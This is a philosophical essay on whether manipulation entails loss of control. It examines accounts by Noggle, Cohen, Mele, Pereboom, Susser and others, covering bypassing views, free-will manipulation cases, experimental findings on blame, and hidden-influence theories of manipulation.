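# Does manipulation require loss of control? Philosophical accounts of manipulation and rational agency

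## What manipulation is and what losing control could mean

Manipulation is a way of influencing what other people think, want or do, and calling someone's behaviour manipulative is usually a criticism. Many philosophers hold that manipulation works by bypassing or undermining the other person's reasoning. If they are right, it seems to follow that manipulated people lose control of what they do. Whether this follows depends on which tactics count as manipulation and what "control" means, and philosophers disagree about both.

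Suppose that Tonya plans to do Y, but Irving wants her to do X. His reasons have not persuaded her, and he is unwilling to use coercion or force. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists ten things Irving might try next. He could make Tonya feel guilty for preferring Y. He could exaggerate the advantages of X, or nag. He could make her doubt her own judgement so that she falls back on his advice, a tactic now called gaslighting. Or he could let her know that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she does Y. Noggle grants that not everyone will accept every item on the list, and that some depend on details he has left out. If Y is seriously immoral, for example, making Tonya feel guilty about wanting to do it may not be manipulative. Still, these are the sorts of thing people mean by "manipulation", so a theory that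 missed most of them would not be a theory of manipulation.

### Between persuasion and coercion

Irving began with rational persuasion, which means offering the target (the person being influenced) reasons and evidence to assess. He has ruled out coercion, which means using threats or force that leave the target no acceptable alternative. His remaining options lie somewhere between the two. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) treats all of these as forms of power in the political scientist Robert Dahl's sense, as ways for one person to get another to do something they would not otherwise have done.

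The definition of manipulation as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion is far too broad. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, calls it a slogan. Smiling at a clerk, wearing a good suit to a job interview and patting a discouraged colleague on the shoulder can all influence people without giving them reasons or threatening them, but normally nobody would call these acts manipulative.

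Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, object that a negative definition relies on a clear understanding of coercion and persuasion, the two ends of the scale, and that philosophers do not have one. Cohen gives an example of how unclear the boundaries are. Someone tells their partner, "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you." Depending on the couple, the same words may be a fair reminder of the consequences of refusing, a way of putting on pressure, or an outright threat.

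Noggle separates the question of how to identify manipulation from the question of when and why it is wrong, which the slogan makes easy to confuse. Anyone who defines manipulation as any influence that is neither coercion nor persuasion, and who also thinks it is always wrong, has to condemn wearing a suit to an interview as well as guilt-tripping someone. The confusion can also lead people to infer how manipulation works from how bad it is. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, suspects that some philosophers reason roughly that since manipulation is wrong and rational persuasion is not, and rational persuasion engages people's reasoning, manipulation must fail to engage it. That conclusion needs independent support.

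Irving's tactics also differ greatly from what "manipulation" usually means in the literature on free will, which is the wholesale rewriting of a person's values or mental states, for example by brain engineering or brainwashing. In a well-known example from Alfred Mele, psychologists secretly remake an academic into a harder worker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this "global manipulation" and distinguishes it from ordinary manipulation, such as nagging and guilt trips. Most philosophers think that global manipulation deprives its victim of free will. It would be a mistake to assume without argument that the same is true of Tonya, but it is reasonable to ask, as Noggle does, whether ordinary manipulation does something similar on a smaller scale.

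### Four senses of losing control

People who say that manipulation takes away control may have any of four things in mind.

They may mean loss of choice, where the target no longer decides at all. If subliminal advertising worked as well as its reputation suggests (it almost certainly does not), a message too brief to notice could send you off to buy a Coke without any thought. Irving does nothing like this to Tonya. If she gives in to his sulking, she has decided to do so, however unhappily. Allen Wood, whom Jongepier and Klenk quote, writes that manipulation influences choice "without quite removing it". Sarah Buss goes further and points out that manipulators typically count on their targets to make a choice of their own.

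A different complaint is that the target loses rational control, meaning that they decide, but not through properly working rational capacities. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. Suppose a surgeon picks the first wording to get a yes. The patient chooses, and could easily say no, but the wording tips her decision even though it is no reason for or against surgery. Philosophers dispute whether the surgeon manipulates her, but either way she has lost some rational control over her choice. Joseph Raz seems to have had this kind of loss in mind when he wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". People can also lose rational control without a manipulator, as when someone alone in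 a kitchen eats a third slice of cake against their own better judgement. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will.

Another factor is resistibility, or how easily the target could refuse. Marcia Baron holds that manipulative pressure differs from coercion mainly in being easier to resist. Cohen tests this with two strangers in an alley who both want your shoes. One is a gang member who will beat you up if you keep them. The other is a rich man who likes toying with people and offers you a million dollars. You might well find the offer harder to resist than the threat, yet Cohen takes the threat to be coercive and the offer to be manipulative. One can doubt that the rich man manipulates anybody. Even so, the person who sells him the shoes has reasoned perfectly well about an offer that was very hard to refuse, so low resistibility need not involve losing rational control. The surgeon's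 patient is in the reverse position, since she could easily have refused.

Finally, the complaint may be about control by another, in which the target's decision is made to serve someone else's aim, whether or not the target's own capacities are impaired. Another of Cohen's cases illustrates this. Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D rather than option A, and Gabby does not mind which she gets. Daphne gives her sensible reasons for B. Once Gabby has settled on B, Daphne gives her sensible reasons for C, and after a while for D, never mentioning where the steps lead. Gabby reasons well throughout, could have stopped at any point, and ends up with something she was content with from the start. But Daphne planned every step, and Cohen thinks she clearly manipulated Gabby. T. M. Scanlon has this sort of loss in mind when he says that people have reason not to want their planning "co-opted".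 So does Massimo Renzo, who argues that manipulators use their targets' practical agency, the capacity to act on reasons, for their own ends.

A single episode can involve different losses for different people. In an example of Joel Rudinow's, which Noggle retells, Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic, but the admitting officer turns him down. Smith climbs a water tower and makes a scene. The police talk him down, take him for a suicide risk, and bring him back to the clinic, where Smith has now left the officer no workable alternative to admitting him. Smith has deceived the police but not the officer, who heard him announce the plan beforehand and whose reasoning is sound. Rudinow thinks that Smith manipulated them all. If so, the officer has come under Smith's control and can hardly refuse him, but has not lost any rational control.

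These distinctions bear on autonomy, which is roughly governing one's own life by one's own values and judgement. Theories of autonomy differ on whether manipulation damages it. Noggle argues that persuasion is harmless because it changes people's inclinations by helping them see the facts better or think harder about what they value, whereas psychological manipulation changes their inclinations in ways that do not reflect facts or good reasons. This account emphasizes rational control, while Buss emphasizes choice. She argues that manipulation does not undermine people's autonomy, since they still choose, and that whatever is wrong with it has relatively little to do with autonomy's value. Noggle and Buss could agree on everything Irving does to Tonya and still disagree about whether she acted autonomously.

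### The argument from bypassed or subverted reason

The suspicion that manipulated people lose control can be put as a short argument:

1. Manipulation bypasses or subverts the target's rational agency.
2. Control over one's action consists in exercising one's rational agency.
3. So the manipulated person loses control over what they do.

Cohen traces the wording of the opening premise to Lawrence Stern, who wrote in the 1970s, and Gorin considers the premise the dominant view in the field. Its defenders use "rational agency" to mean a set of capacities, which Gorin lists. People with these capacities can assess and revise their beliefs by the basic rules of logic. They can weigh their options by their own beliefs, values and preferences, adjust all three when they learn something new, and act on their judgement about what they have most reason to do. Bypassing these capacities means producing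 a belief, desire or action without engaging them, as in the fantasy about subliminal advertising. Subverting them means engaging them but hindering their operation. For example, if Irving makes Tonya distrust her own judgement, she still thinks about what to do, but less well.

Many philosophers have found this view attractive because it fits many cases that otherwise have little in common and explains how manipulation differs from rational persuasion.

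The premise about control has support from the free will debate, where some philosophers explain what is wrong with global manipulation in similar terms. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* calls these accounts "bypassing views". On these views, the victim's new attitudes are a problem partly because they arose in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life. The premise is also plausible in its own right, since a person who acts on their own judgement is in charge of what they do in a way that a sleepwalker is not.

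Even if both premises are true, the conclusion covers only rational control. It does not follow that manipulated people make no choice or could not have refused. If the argument fails, that would not show that they are in control in every sense that matters, because Gabby's complaint against Daphne, if she has one, does not depend on any fault in Gabby's reasoning. The word "subverts" also leaves open how much control is lost. Someone whose reasoning a manipulator has hindered is usually still reasoning to some extent, so in such a case the argument may establish at most that they have lost some control, and how much would vary with the tactic.

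### How cases can refute a definition

Defenders of the opening premise treat it as a necessary condition, a feature that every instance of manipulation must have. One clear case of manipulation that lacks the feature is enough to refute such a claim. Suppose somebody proposes that all manipulation involves deception. A child who nags for an ice cream deceives nobody, so if nagging is manipulation, the proposal is false, even though much manipulation is deceptive. A sufficient condition is a feature whose presence guarantees manipulation, so a counterexample must have the feature without being manipulation. The smile at the clerk's desk is a counterexample to the claim that being "influence that is neither coercion nor persuasion" is sufficient for manipulation. Gorin attacks the bypass-or-subvert premise as a necessary condition, with cases that include manipulators who offer only good reasons.

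A philosopher whose definition faces a counterexample can always reply that the case is not really manipulation, and it is often hard to say who is right. This is one reason Jongepier and Klenk are wary of testing definitions against counterexamples. The method also relies on intuitions that may belong mostly to philosophers from rich Western countries, and instances of manipulation may have no feature in common, only a loose resemblance to some central cases. If there is no common feature, a counterexample still refutes a claim about all manipulation, but the claim may still describe what usually happens.

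Some philosophers define attempted manipulation and others define successful manipulation, and a case can count for or against the argument only once we know which is meant. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines acting manipulatively as trying to lead someone astray. He models it on lying, since a person who asserts what they disbelieve has lied whether or not anyone believes them. One of his examples is Satan tempting Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, to turn stones into bread. In the Gospel story Christ refuses, so he loses no control in any of the four senses, but on this definition Satan has still acted manipulatively. Rudinow also defines attempted manipulation. The political theorist Alan Ware, by contrast, holds that A has manipulated B only if A's intervention actually changes B's tastes, values or choices, or the reasons behind them.

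The claim that manipulation requires loss of control has to be about successful manipulation. If mere attempts counted, the claim would be trivially false, and neither side of the debate is interested in that result. Manipulation succeeds only if the tactic is what moves the target. Suppose Tonya does X after a week of Irving's nagging, but does it because she has found a good reason of her own. Irving has tried to manipulate her and has got what he wanted, but he has not manipulated her into doing X.

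## When rational agency is bypassed altogether

If manipulation ever takes away all control, it should do so in cases of strict bypassing, where the target's rational capacities play no part. The clearest examples are thought experiments from the free will debate. In some, the manipulator tampers with a decision, and in others with a passing urge or with everything the target values. What the target loses depends on which of these the manipulator changes.

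Harry Frankfurt published one of the best-known examples in 1969. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his own involvement. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide as Black wishes, Black does nothing. Otherwise, Black will ensure that decision, perhaps by tampering directly with Jones's brain. As it happens, Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants. Many philosophers think that Jones is then responsible even though he could not have decided otherwise. As *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* explains, a person in this position deliberates exactly as he would have if nobody were watching.

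As long as Black stays idle, then, Jones has no alternative but still chooses rationally. Black would have bypassed Jones's reasoning only by intervening to produce the decision. Someone can therefore be entirely at another person's mercy without that person having manipulated them.

### New values overnight

Other imaginary manipulators change what a person cares about but let them make their own decisions. In Alfred Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, Ann happily does philosophy twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many other things more, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean tries to persuade Beth to be like Ann. When that fails, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them, all without either woman's knowledge. Beth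 now wants to work as much as Ann does.

Mele later devised a pair of cases about killers. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was young, he had mixed feelings about his taste for torturing animals, so he freely set out to get rid of his reservations and succeeded. One day he stalks and kills a homeless man. Sweet Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists erases her values overnight and implants Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour George. She thinks the desire over, finds that it fits her values, sees no good reason to hold back as long as she can get away with it, and kills him that afternoon. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for the killing he commits and Sally is not, although the two now have similar values and may be equally good at recognising reasons and deliberating.

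Beth and Sally can both still choose. Sally notices an odd desire, checks it against her values, considers whether she can get away with it, and acts on her conclusion. But the psychologists bypassed Beth's capacities for control over her mental life. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* (De Marco, 2022) describes these as capacities to assess one's values, endorse them, and keep or change them after reflection. Beth used these capacities for years to arrive at her old way of life. She had no chance to apply them to her new values before she acquired those values, and now she has to judge her values by standards she acquired at the same time. She has lost rational control over what she values, but her decision to stay late at the office still follows sensibly from the values she has.

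Beth's case is a problem for the claim that control over one's action consists in exercising one's rational agency. She exercises hers all day, so anyone who thinks she has lost control must mean either that she lost control over where her motives came from or that her dean now controls her.

Robert Kane calls the dean's kind of power "covert nonconstraining control". A locked door or a threat gets in the way of what people want, and they notice. A covert nonconstraining controller arranges in advance what people will want, so they willingly do as the controller wishes and feel no constraint. Kane illustrates this with *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a community whose members can do whatever they like, but whose planners have conditioned them from childhood to like what the planners think they should. If Kane is right that this is a form of control, then feeling free is poor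 evidence that no one else controls you.

Mele's example of Carl suggests that people are sometimes responsible for acting on an attitude that arose through bypassing. Carl has promised himself not to snack for six months. He feels a few resistible urges to snack every day and occasionally gives in. Suppose that a manipulator flashes subliminal "snack" messages at him, adding about one urge a day. Carl yields to these added urges about 5% of the time, which comes to roughly nine extra snacks in six months. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for a snack depends on whether the manipulator caused the urge behind it.

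Mele therefore sets a much higher bar. On his view, a person is not directly responsible for an action if all of the following hold:

1. For years, the person's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. The person was responsible for having those values.
3. Very recent bypassing, to which the person did not consent and for which they are not responsible, suddenly and radically changed their values and made the action attractive.
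4. Because of the change, the person either cannot bring themselves to do otherwise, or could do so only thanks to other values that the bypassing put there.

The inability in the last condition is the kind people attribute to Martin Luther, who supposedly said he could "do no other". Luther was physically able to back down, but he saw the case for standing firm so clearly that he could not seriously consider anything else. Sally, with Chuck's values, may be unable to spare George in the same sense. Carl's values have hardly changed, so the conditions do not excuse him.

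### Does it matter who did it?

Suppose that Natalie is as sweet as Sally was, and that a freak electromagnetic storm changes her values while she sleeps, in the same way that the psychologists changed Sally's. She too gets up, deliberates and kills her neighbour. If Natalie is not responsible, bypassing views can explain why, because the storm bypassed her capacities as thoroughly as any psychologist could. Manipulation cannot be the explanation, since nobody manipulated her.

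Bypassing views also cannot explain some cases. In another of Mele's stories, the goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of her universe, which is deterministic, meaning that the past and the laws allow only one future. She creates a zygote that will grow into Ernie, knowing that he will one day bring the event about. Nobody interferes with Ernie after that. He acquires his values as everyone else does, yet many philosophers doubt that he is fully responsible. Defenders of manipulator-focused views can say that Ernie lacks full responsibility because another agent set him up. They usually have to add that Natalie is responsible, and many of them willingly do.

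Gideon Yaffe argues that the presence of an agent matters, even if the change is the same, because manipulators keep track of their targets. He imagines someone who grows up confined to a dark room because a captor wants to make him docile, and someone else who suffers the same confinement and conditioning by bad luck. If the captive begins to develop differently, the captor puts him back on course, but nobody does this to the unlucky person. Yaffe thinks the captive therefore has fewer possible lives open to him.

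*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* raises two difficulties for this idea. First, if Sally's psychologists died as soon as they finished, she would seem no freer. Yaffe could reply that such powerful manipulators do all their tracking in advance, by planning for anything that might go wrong. Second, being ready to intervene cannot be enough to undermine responsibility. Black watches Jones and stands ready to correct him, exactly as the captor does, but Jones seems responsible when Black does nothing.

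Much of this debate is about determinism, and especially Derk Pereboom's four-case argument. Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons in all four cases. In the first, neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to deliberate, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to guarantee that he decides to kill her. In the second, neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time. In the third, his home and community trained him to reason that way. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first case, that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters to his responsibility, and therefore that he is not responsible in the fourth. This threatens compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible even if determinism is true.

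Xiaofei Liu's version of the story, "machine induction", replaces the neuroscientists with a machine that sends out radio signals at random and that no one designed or controls. As Plum grows up, the signals give him his character and his ways of reasoning, and also prompt particular thoughts, but he happens to end up thinking like an ordinary person. He kills White. Liu sees no relevant difference between this Plum and anyone else in a deterministic world, and concludes that Plum is responsible. Liu argues that this gives defenders of bypassing views a dilemma. If they excuse Plum, they must excuse everyone in a deterministic world and give up compatibilism. If they hold him responsible, they must also hold him responsible when a manipulator sends the signals, which is the verdict they wanted to avoid.

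De Marco replies that Liu's story fails to distinguish two cases. If the signals suddenly turn a gentle Plum into someone who finds killing attractive, as the psychologists did with Sally, then Plum is not responsible. But this implies nothing about ordinary people, who have capacities for assessing their values and often use them, even if determinism is true. If the signals instead work more like a provoking remark from a friend, then Plum is responsible, and would remain so if a manipulator had sent them. De Marco does not think this is hard to accept. He suggests that Plum may be partly responsible in the many possible cases in between, where the signals change more than a passing thought but less than a whole character, and that he is less responsible the more severe the change.

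De Marco's reply seems right about what happens to the target's own capacities. A storm, a machine and a team of psychologists can do the same damage to them, and the damage comes in degrees. But Beth can complain that she is living the life her dean chose for her, a complaint Natalie cannot make against the storm. The two camps may partly be describing different losses. Bypassing views fit the loss of rational control over one's values, whereas manipulator-focused views fit control by another, which by definition requires another agent.

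Some philosophers deny that either loss removes responsibility. Frankfurt held that how freely people act does not depend on the origin of the conditions that lead them to act, which commits him to holding Sally responsible. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, survey several ways to make this conclusion easier to accept. Michael McKenna, for example, has suggested that someone like Sally is just as responsible for the killing as someone like Chuck, but that Chuck is also responsible for the character he acts from. McKenna has also reversed Pereboom's argument. He argues that an open-minded person should start out undecided about whether the ordinary Plum is responsible and, if the four cases are alike, should end up undecided about the first case too. Even someone who accepts all this can agree that Sally had no say in becoming a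 person who kills.

### Whether the target acts at all

Sally's psychologists left her to make the decision herself. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that Plum, in Pereboom's first case, does not make his own decision, which would mean that the manipulation deprives him of choice.

The argument starts from a standard theory that people act intentionally when their own desires and intentions cause their behaviour in the right way. Donald Davidson's example of a nervous climber shows why "in the right way" is needed. The climber is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire caused the movement that would satisfy it, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal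 chain.

In some deviant chains the path from intention to behaviour runs through a second person. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads Peacocke's intentions from his brain and decides to produce the motor impulses needed to carry them out. Peacocke's arm moves just as he intended. But whether it moves is up to the neurophysiologist, so most philosophers who discuss the example deny that Peacocke has moved it intentionally. Buckareff thinks that Plum is in the same position. On his theory, people exercise agency only if they form an intention from within in response to reasons, and guide the process themselves until they have carried that intention out. Plum intends to make up his mind about White, but the neuroscientists, who know this, take over guiding the process and intervene in his brain to guarantee that he decides to kill her.

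Peacocke's neurophysiologist carries out the intention Peacocke already has, whereas Plum has not yet decided anything. Buckareff replies that the chain can be deviant even if the intentions do not match. If Maria means to donate to Oxfam, and a neuroscientist intervenes to ensure only that she donates to some famine relief organisation, the chain is still deviant. Buckareff agrees that some detours are harmless, such as a prosthetic device that replaces damaged brain tissue and enables Plum to make decisions. Buckareff says the same of neuroscientists who have pledged always to help Plum achieve his own goals, and with whom Plum would share responsibility. Plum loses his agency when the neuroscientists instead steer the process towards an outcome of their own.

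The comparison with Peacocke is open to doubt. Once Peacocke has formed his intention, nothing else he does affects his arm. Pereboom's Plum still has some reasoning to do after the neuroscientists press the button, and Pereboom stipulates that Plum's thoughts and actions keep the regular connections typical of genuine agency. One could just as well say that the neuroscientists have made Plum more selfish and then let him think. Buckareff answers that they leave him no possibility of deciding otherwise. But that was equally true of Jones, so the argument has to rest on what their interference does to Plum's reasoning. Even if it succeeds, it covers only manipulators who interfere with the process of deciding, and not Sally's psychologists, who had finished before she woke up.

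### How people judge manipulated agents

Philosophers' arguments about Plum and Sally rely heavily on intuitions, and psychologists have investigated whether other people share them. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven online experiments in the United States, each with 480 participants. Murray and Lombrozo wrote six stories in which a chain of events leads to a death. In one, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee far below. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone. He jumps up on purpose, knocking over the table and killing Cedric, sitting opposite, as the tourist planned. In a contrasting version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric because he would rather do that than be scalded.

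Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the businessman caused the death, acted of his own free will, was morally responsible and deserved blame. Murray and Lombrozo averaged the answers into one score. They changed one feature at a time to see which aspects of manipulation made people more lenient. It made no significant difference whether the first link in the chain was a human being, whether that person acted intentionally, or whether they foresaw what the businessman would do. The table gives the results for the features that did matter, in the versions where the second person intended the death.

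| Feature of the first person's influence | Responsibility of the second person with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full manipulation, compared with a non-human cause | 3.52 | 5.74 |
| Intending the second person's action | 5.47 | 5.83 |
| Also intending the death | 4.87 | 5.44 |
| Bypassing the second person's reasoning, compared with changing their surroundings | 3.63 | 5.42 |

Bypassing had by far the largest effect of any single feature, and the average fell below the midpoint of the scale only when it was present. Murray and Lombrozo think this counts against arguments like Pereboom's. If people excuse Plum only when someone bypasses his reasoning, then he differs in a relevant way from ordinary people in a deterministic world, whose reasoning still guides what they do. The results also suggest that people don't think bypassing removes responsibility entirely. The average of 3.63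 indicates only slight disagreement, although the average for free will alone was lower, at 2.78.

A manipulator's intentions seem to matter even when the target's rational agency is not bypassed. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw told 78 people about hungry industrial workers who raid a village, steal food and kill innocent people. In one version, the government had caused the food shortage on purpose so that the workers would attack. In the other, it had caused the shortage by accident. The workers knew nothing of the government's plans in either version. Average agreement that the workers should be blamed was 4.35 when the government had planned the attack and 5.32 when it had not. In a second study, with 334 people, the government always planned an attack, but the workers were blamed slightly more when they raided a different village from the one it intended (4.27 against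 3.89). Further studies indicated that participants blamed the workers less because they saw the government as controlling them. If so, people treat control by another as a partial excuse, even when the target's reasoning is the same with or without it.

Murray and Lombrozo report a related finding by Adam Feltz, that people excuse someone less when a brain tumour causes the behaviour than when a manipulator does. This gives some support to views that focus on the manipulator. The argument about Ernie gives them less, since *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* (2022) reports that very few people share the intuitions it relies on. People also seem to care whether the target is an exception. In *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect*, participants judged an agent less free and less responsible if she was the only manipulated person in her universe than if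 everyone was manipulated. Being the only one does not make her own capacities any worse, so these judgements do not depend only on how much control she has lost.

### Does anything in ordinary life work like this?

Outside fiction, the usual examples of bypassing are subliminal advertising, hypnosis and behavioural conditioning. The scare over subliminal advertising began in 1957, when the market researcher James Vicary announced that he had raised sales of Coca-Cola and popcorn at a cinema by flashing messages on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. He later admitted that he had too little data to mean anything. Subliminal messages may still have some effect. In a 2006 laboratory study by Karremans, Stroebe and Claus, flashing the name of an iced tea made people more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty. This effect is much closer to the case of Carl and his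 snacks than to Sally's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, popular accounts, and sometimes philosophical ones, wildly exaggerate the power of all three techniques.

Claims about the power of advertising in general have also been challenged. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the consumer to a man whom demons fill with a passion "sometimes for silk shirts, sometimes for kitchenware". Michael Phillips later collected a large body of evidence and concluded that some advertising is manipulative, but that critics vastly overestimate its power over consumers.

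Weak bypassing, by contrast, is probably very common. McKenna mentions bad digestion and a spike in blood sugar, which might shift someone's attention and so affect what they decide. A manipulator could exploit such influences deliberately. Eric Cave describes "motive manipulation", which works on motives the target is not conscious of having. But influences like these usually add an urge or mood, and the person still has to decide what to do about it.

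Irving's tactics do not go even that far. If he charms Tonya, she comes to want to please him and weighs that against her reasons for doing Y. His warning that her friends will disapprove and his threat to sulk both give her something to consider. When he exaggerates the advantages of X, she reasons from false information. A guilt trip depends on her having a conscience and thinking about what she owes people. He comes closest to bypassing her rational agency when he puts her into a mood that makes X seem more appropriate than it is. He might create the mood without her thinking about it at all, for example by playing the right music, but she would still make the decision herself while in that mood.

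The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that none of the ten tactics completely bypasses Tonya's capacity for rational deliberation. Defining manipulation as strict bypassing would therefore exclude nearly everything people ordinarily call manipulation. Philosophers who want to keep the idea of bypassing have had to weaken it, and many now say only that a manipulative influence escapes the target's conscious attention.

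## Hidden influence and whether awareness restores control

If Irving plays music that puts Tonya in a generous mood, she probably won't think about the music when she decides what to do. On the hidden influence view, this lack of awareness is essential to manipulation. The view suggests that a target who became aware of the influence could take it into account and so regain control.

### What the manipulator hides

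Alan Ware's 1981 account is an early version of this idea. For A to manipulate B, Ware requires that B's values, choices or reasons actually change, and that A restrict or "structure" B's alternatives so that B becomes more likely to choose as A wishes. Withholding information is his example of structuring. A must also be in a position where people would normally hold a moral agent responsible for the results. Finally, B must either not know or not understand how A affects his choices. Noggle reads Ware as holding that this ignorance distinguishes manipulation from other kinds of influence.

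In 2005, Alan Strudler proposed that changing a person's behaviour through a chain of events counts as manipulation if the chain works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". This condition requires more than ignorance. Suppose Tonya never realises why Irving chose the music, but it would have softened her just as much if he had told her. She is as ignorant as Ware requires, but Irving's success does not depend on her ignorance, so Strudler's condition is not met.

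*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum 2019) gives the most influential recent version of the hidden-influence view. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the target is not conscious of it and could not easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. In one example, someone gets a partner to clean the house by pretending that the partner's mother is coming to visit. The partner reasons sensibly from a false belief. Other manipulators work on desires and emotions, or exploit mental shortcuts such as the tendency to follow the crowd. Persuasion and coercion are usually open, whereas people often learn only later that they were manipulated, and then they feel "played".

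Sometimes targets fail to notice something in themselves, as with the unconscious motives in Eric Cave's account of motive manipulation. Cave contrasts these with "concerns", the things people consciously favour. An estate agent might bake bread in the kitchen whenever she shows a house. A buyer who smells the bread, and even guesses why it is there, may not realise that it has stirred a longing for his grandmother's home, so he knows about the influence but not the motive it works on. Cave also includes "quasi-hypnotic techniques" and crude conditioning, but he does not think all manipulation is of this kind.

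### From not noticing to not controlling

Susser and colleagues argue that concealment matters because people can allow for an influence only if they know about it. People are influenced all the time but do not usually feel manipulated, because they can reflect on these influences and take them into account. If Tonya knows that Irving wants her to do X, she may discount his praise of X or decide to humour him, but she can do neither if she doesn't know. Susser and colleagues conclude that manipulation disrupts people's capacity for self-authorship.

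It is close to a truism that people cannot weigh an influence they do not notice, though habit may still protect them from it. For example, someone who sleeps on every large purchase can escape sales tricks she has never heard of. It is a much bolder claim that people can correct for the influences they do notice, and it does not hold for all of them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two lines of equal length look unequal, even to people who have measured them. Those people can correct their beliefs, but only because they know the size of the error. Tonya might realise that the music has affected her without knowing how much of her enthusiasm for X it caused.

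Hidden influence leaves people their choice, so any control they lose would have to be rational control or the chance to resist. But in another paper, the same three authors describe a case in which the target seems to reason well. You love martinis and plan to spend the evening drinking, though you agree that you shouldn't. Your friends know that you worry about your weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You read the articles, unaware of the plan, and stay sober. The three authors think that your friends have manipulated you.

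If so, it is hard to see what rational control you have lost. You acted on true and relevant information, and by your own standards you made a better decision than you would have made otherwise. But you had no say in whether your friends should steer you. This is control by another, and you are in much the same position as Gabby, who had good reasons at every step but didn't know where Daphne was taking her. The three authors accept that people can decide rationally under manipulation, and they hold that awareness is what counts.

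*Autonomy and online manipulation* criticises their inference from manipulation to a loss of autonomy. It argues that a manipulated person can remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy has to show it by testing. The martini case supports this reply, at least on theories that identify autonomy with acting on one's own values after reflection. The case will not persuade anyone who thinks that autonomy also requires knowing who is trying to direct you.

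### Manipulation in the open

Michael Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects the hidden influence view because some manipulation is open, but he sees why the view is tempting. If the target can see exactly what the manipulator is doing and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with the influence. If she goes along unwillingly, it starts to look like coercion. Manipulation therefore seems to be a distinct category only if it is hidden.

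He borrows one of his cases from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks it should. She cancels the trip. The case does not require any of Mike's influence to be hidden from Janice.

In a harsher case from Moti Gorin, Adams is competing for a promotion with Wilson, a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, without hiding that he wants her to relapse. During a stressful period she gives in, her work suffers, and he gets the job. Irving's nagging and the peer pressure he invokes are open too, although they may work mainly by making it unpleasant to refuse. If any of these tactics is manipulative, then manipulation does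 not have to be hidden.

Susser and colleagues suspect that people who tempt or guilt-trip others openly have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed. They say we can still call such people manipulative because they often attempt manipulation, but that the attempt succeeds only when the target is unaware of it. This explanation fits some guilt trips, but not Adams, who never tries to hide anything, or a child who asks for an ice cream for the fifteenth time. Calling Mike's attempt a failure is also odd, since Janice stays at home because of what he said.

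Elsewhere the three authors argue that open temptation is never manipulation. If the target cannot resist it, the tempter has coerced her, and if she could resist but doesn't, she has simply acted for a bad reason. Neither claim is convincing. Cohen's example of a rich man who offers a million dollars for a pair of shoes suggests that an offer can be very hard to refuse without being coercive. And we would expect someone who is being manipulated to act for a bad reason, so acting for one rules out manipulation only if we already assume that manipulation must be hidden.

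### Hidden intentions and deniable ones

Perhaps manipulators can influence someone openly as long as they hide their purpose. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Othello hears every word Iago says to him, but he thinks Iago is speaking as a friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that people who know someone is trying to influence them, but not why, may see no need to think about whether to resist.

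Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, develops a similar view for politics. He defines manipulation as an intentional attempt to get someone to want, intend or do something other than what the manipulator believes they already want, intend or do, using methods that "obscure and render deniable" the manipulator's intentions. He means the definition to leave open whether a given act of manipulation is wrong. His examples include a lobbying organisation that prints its material to look like a utility bill, and callers who falsely tell minority voters that their polling places have closed.

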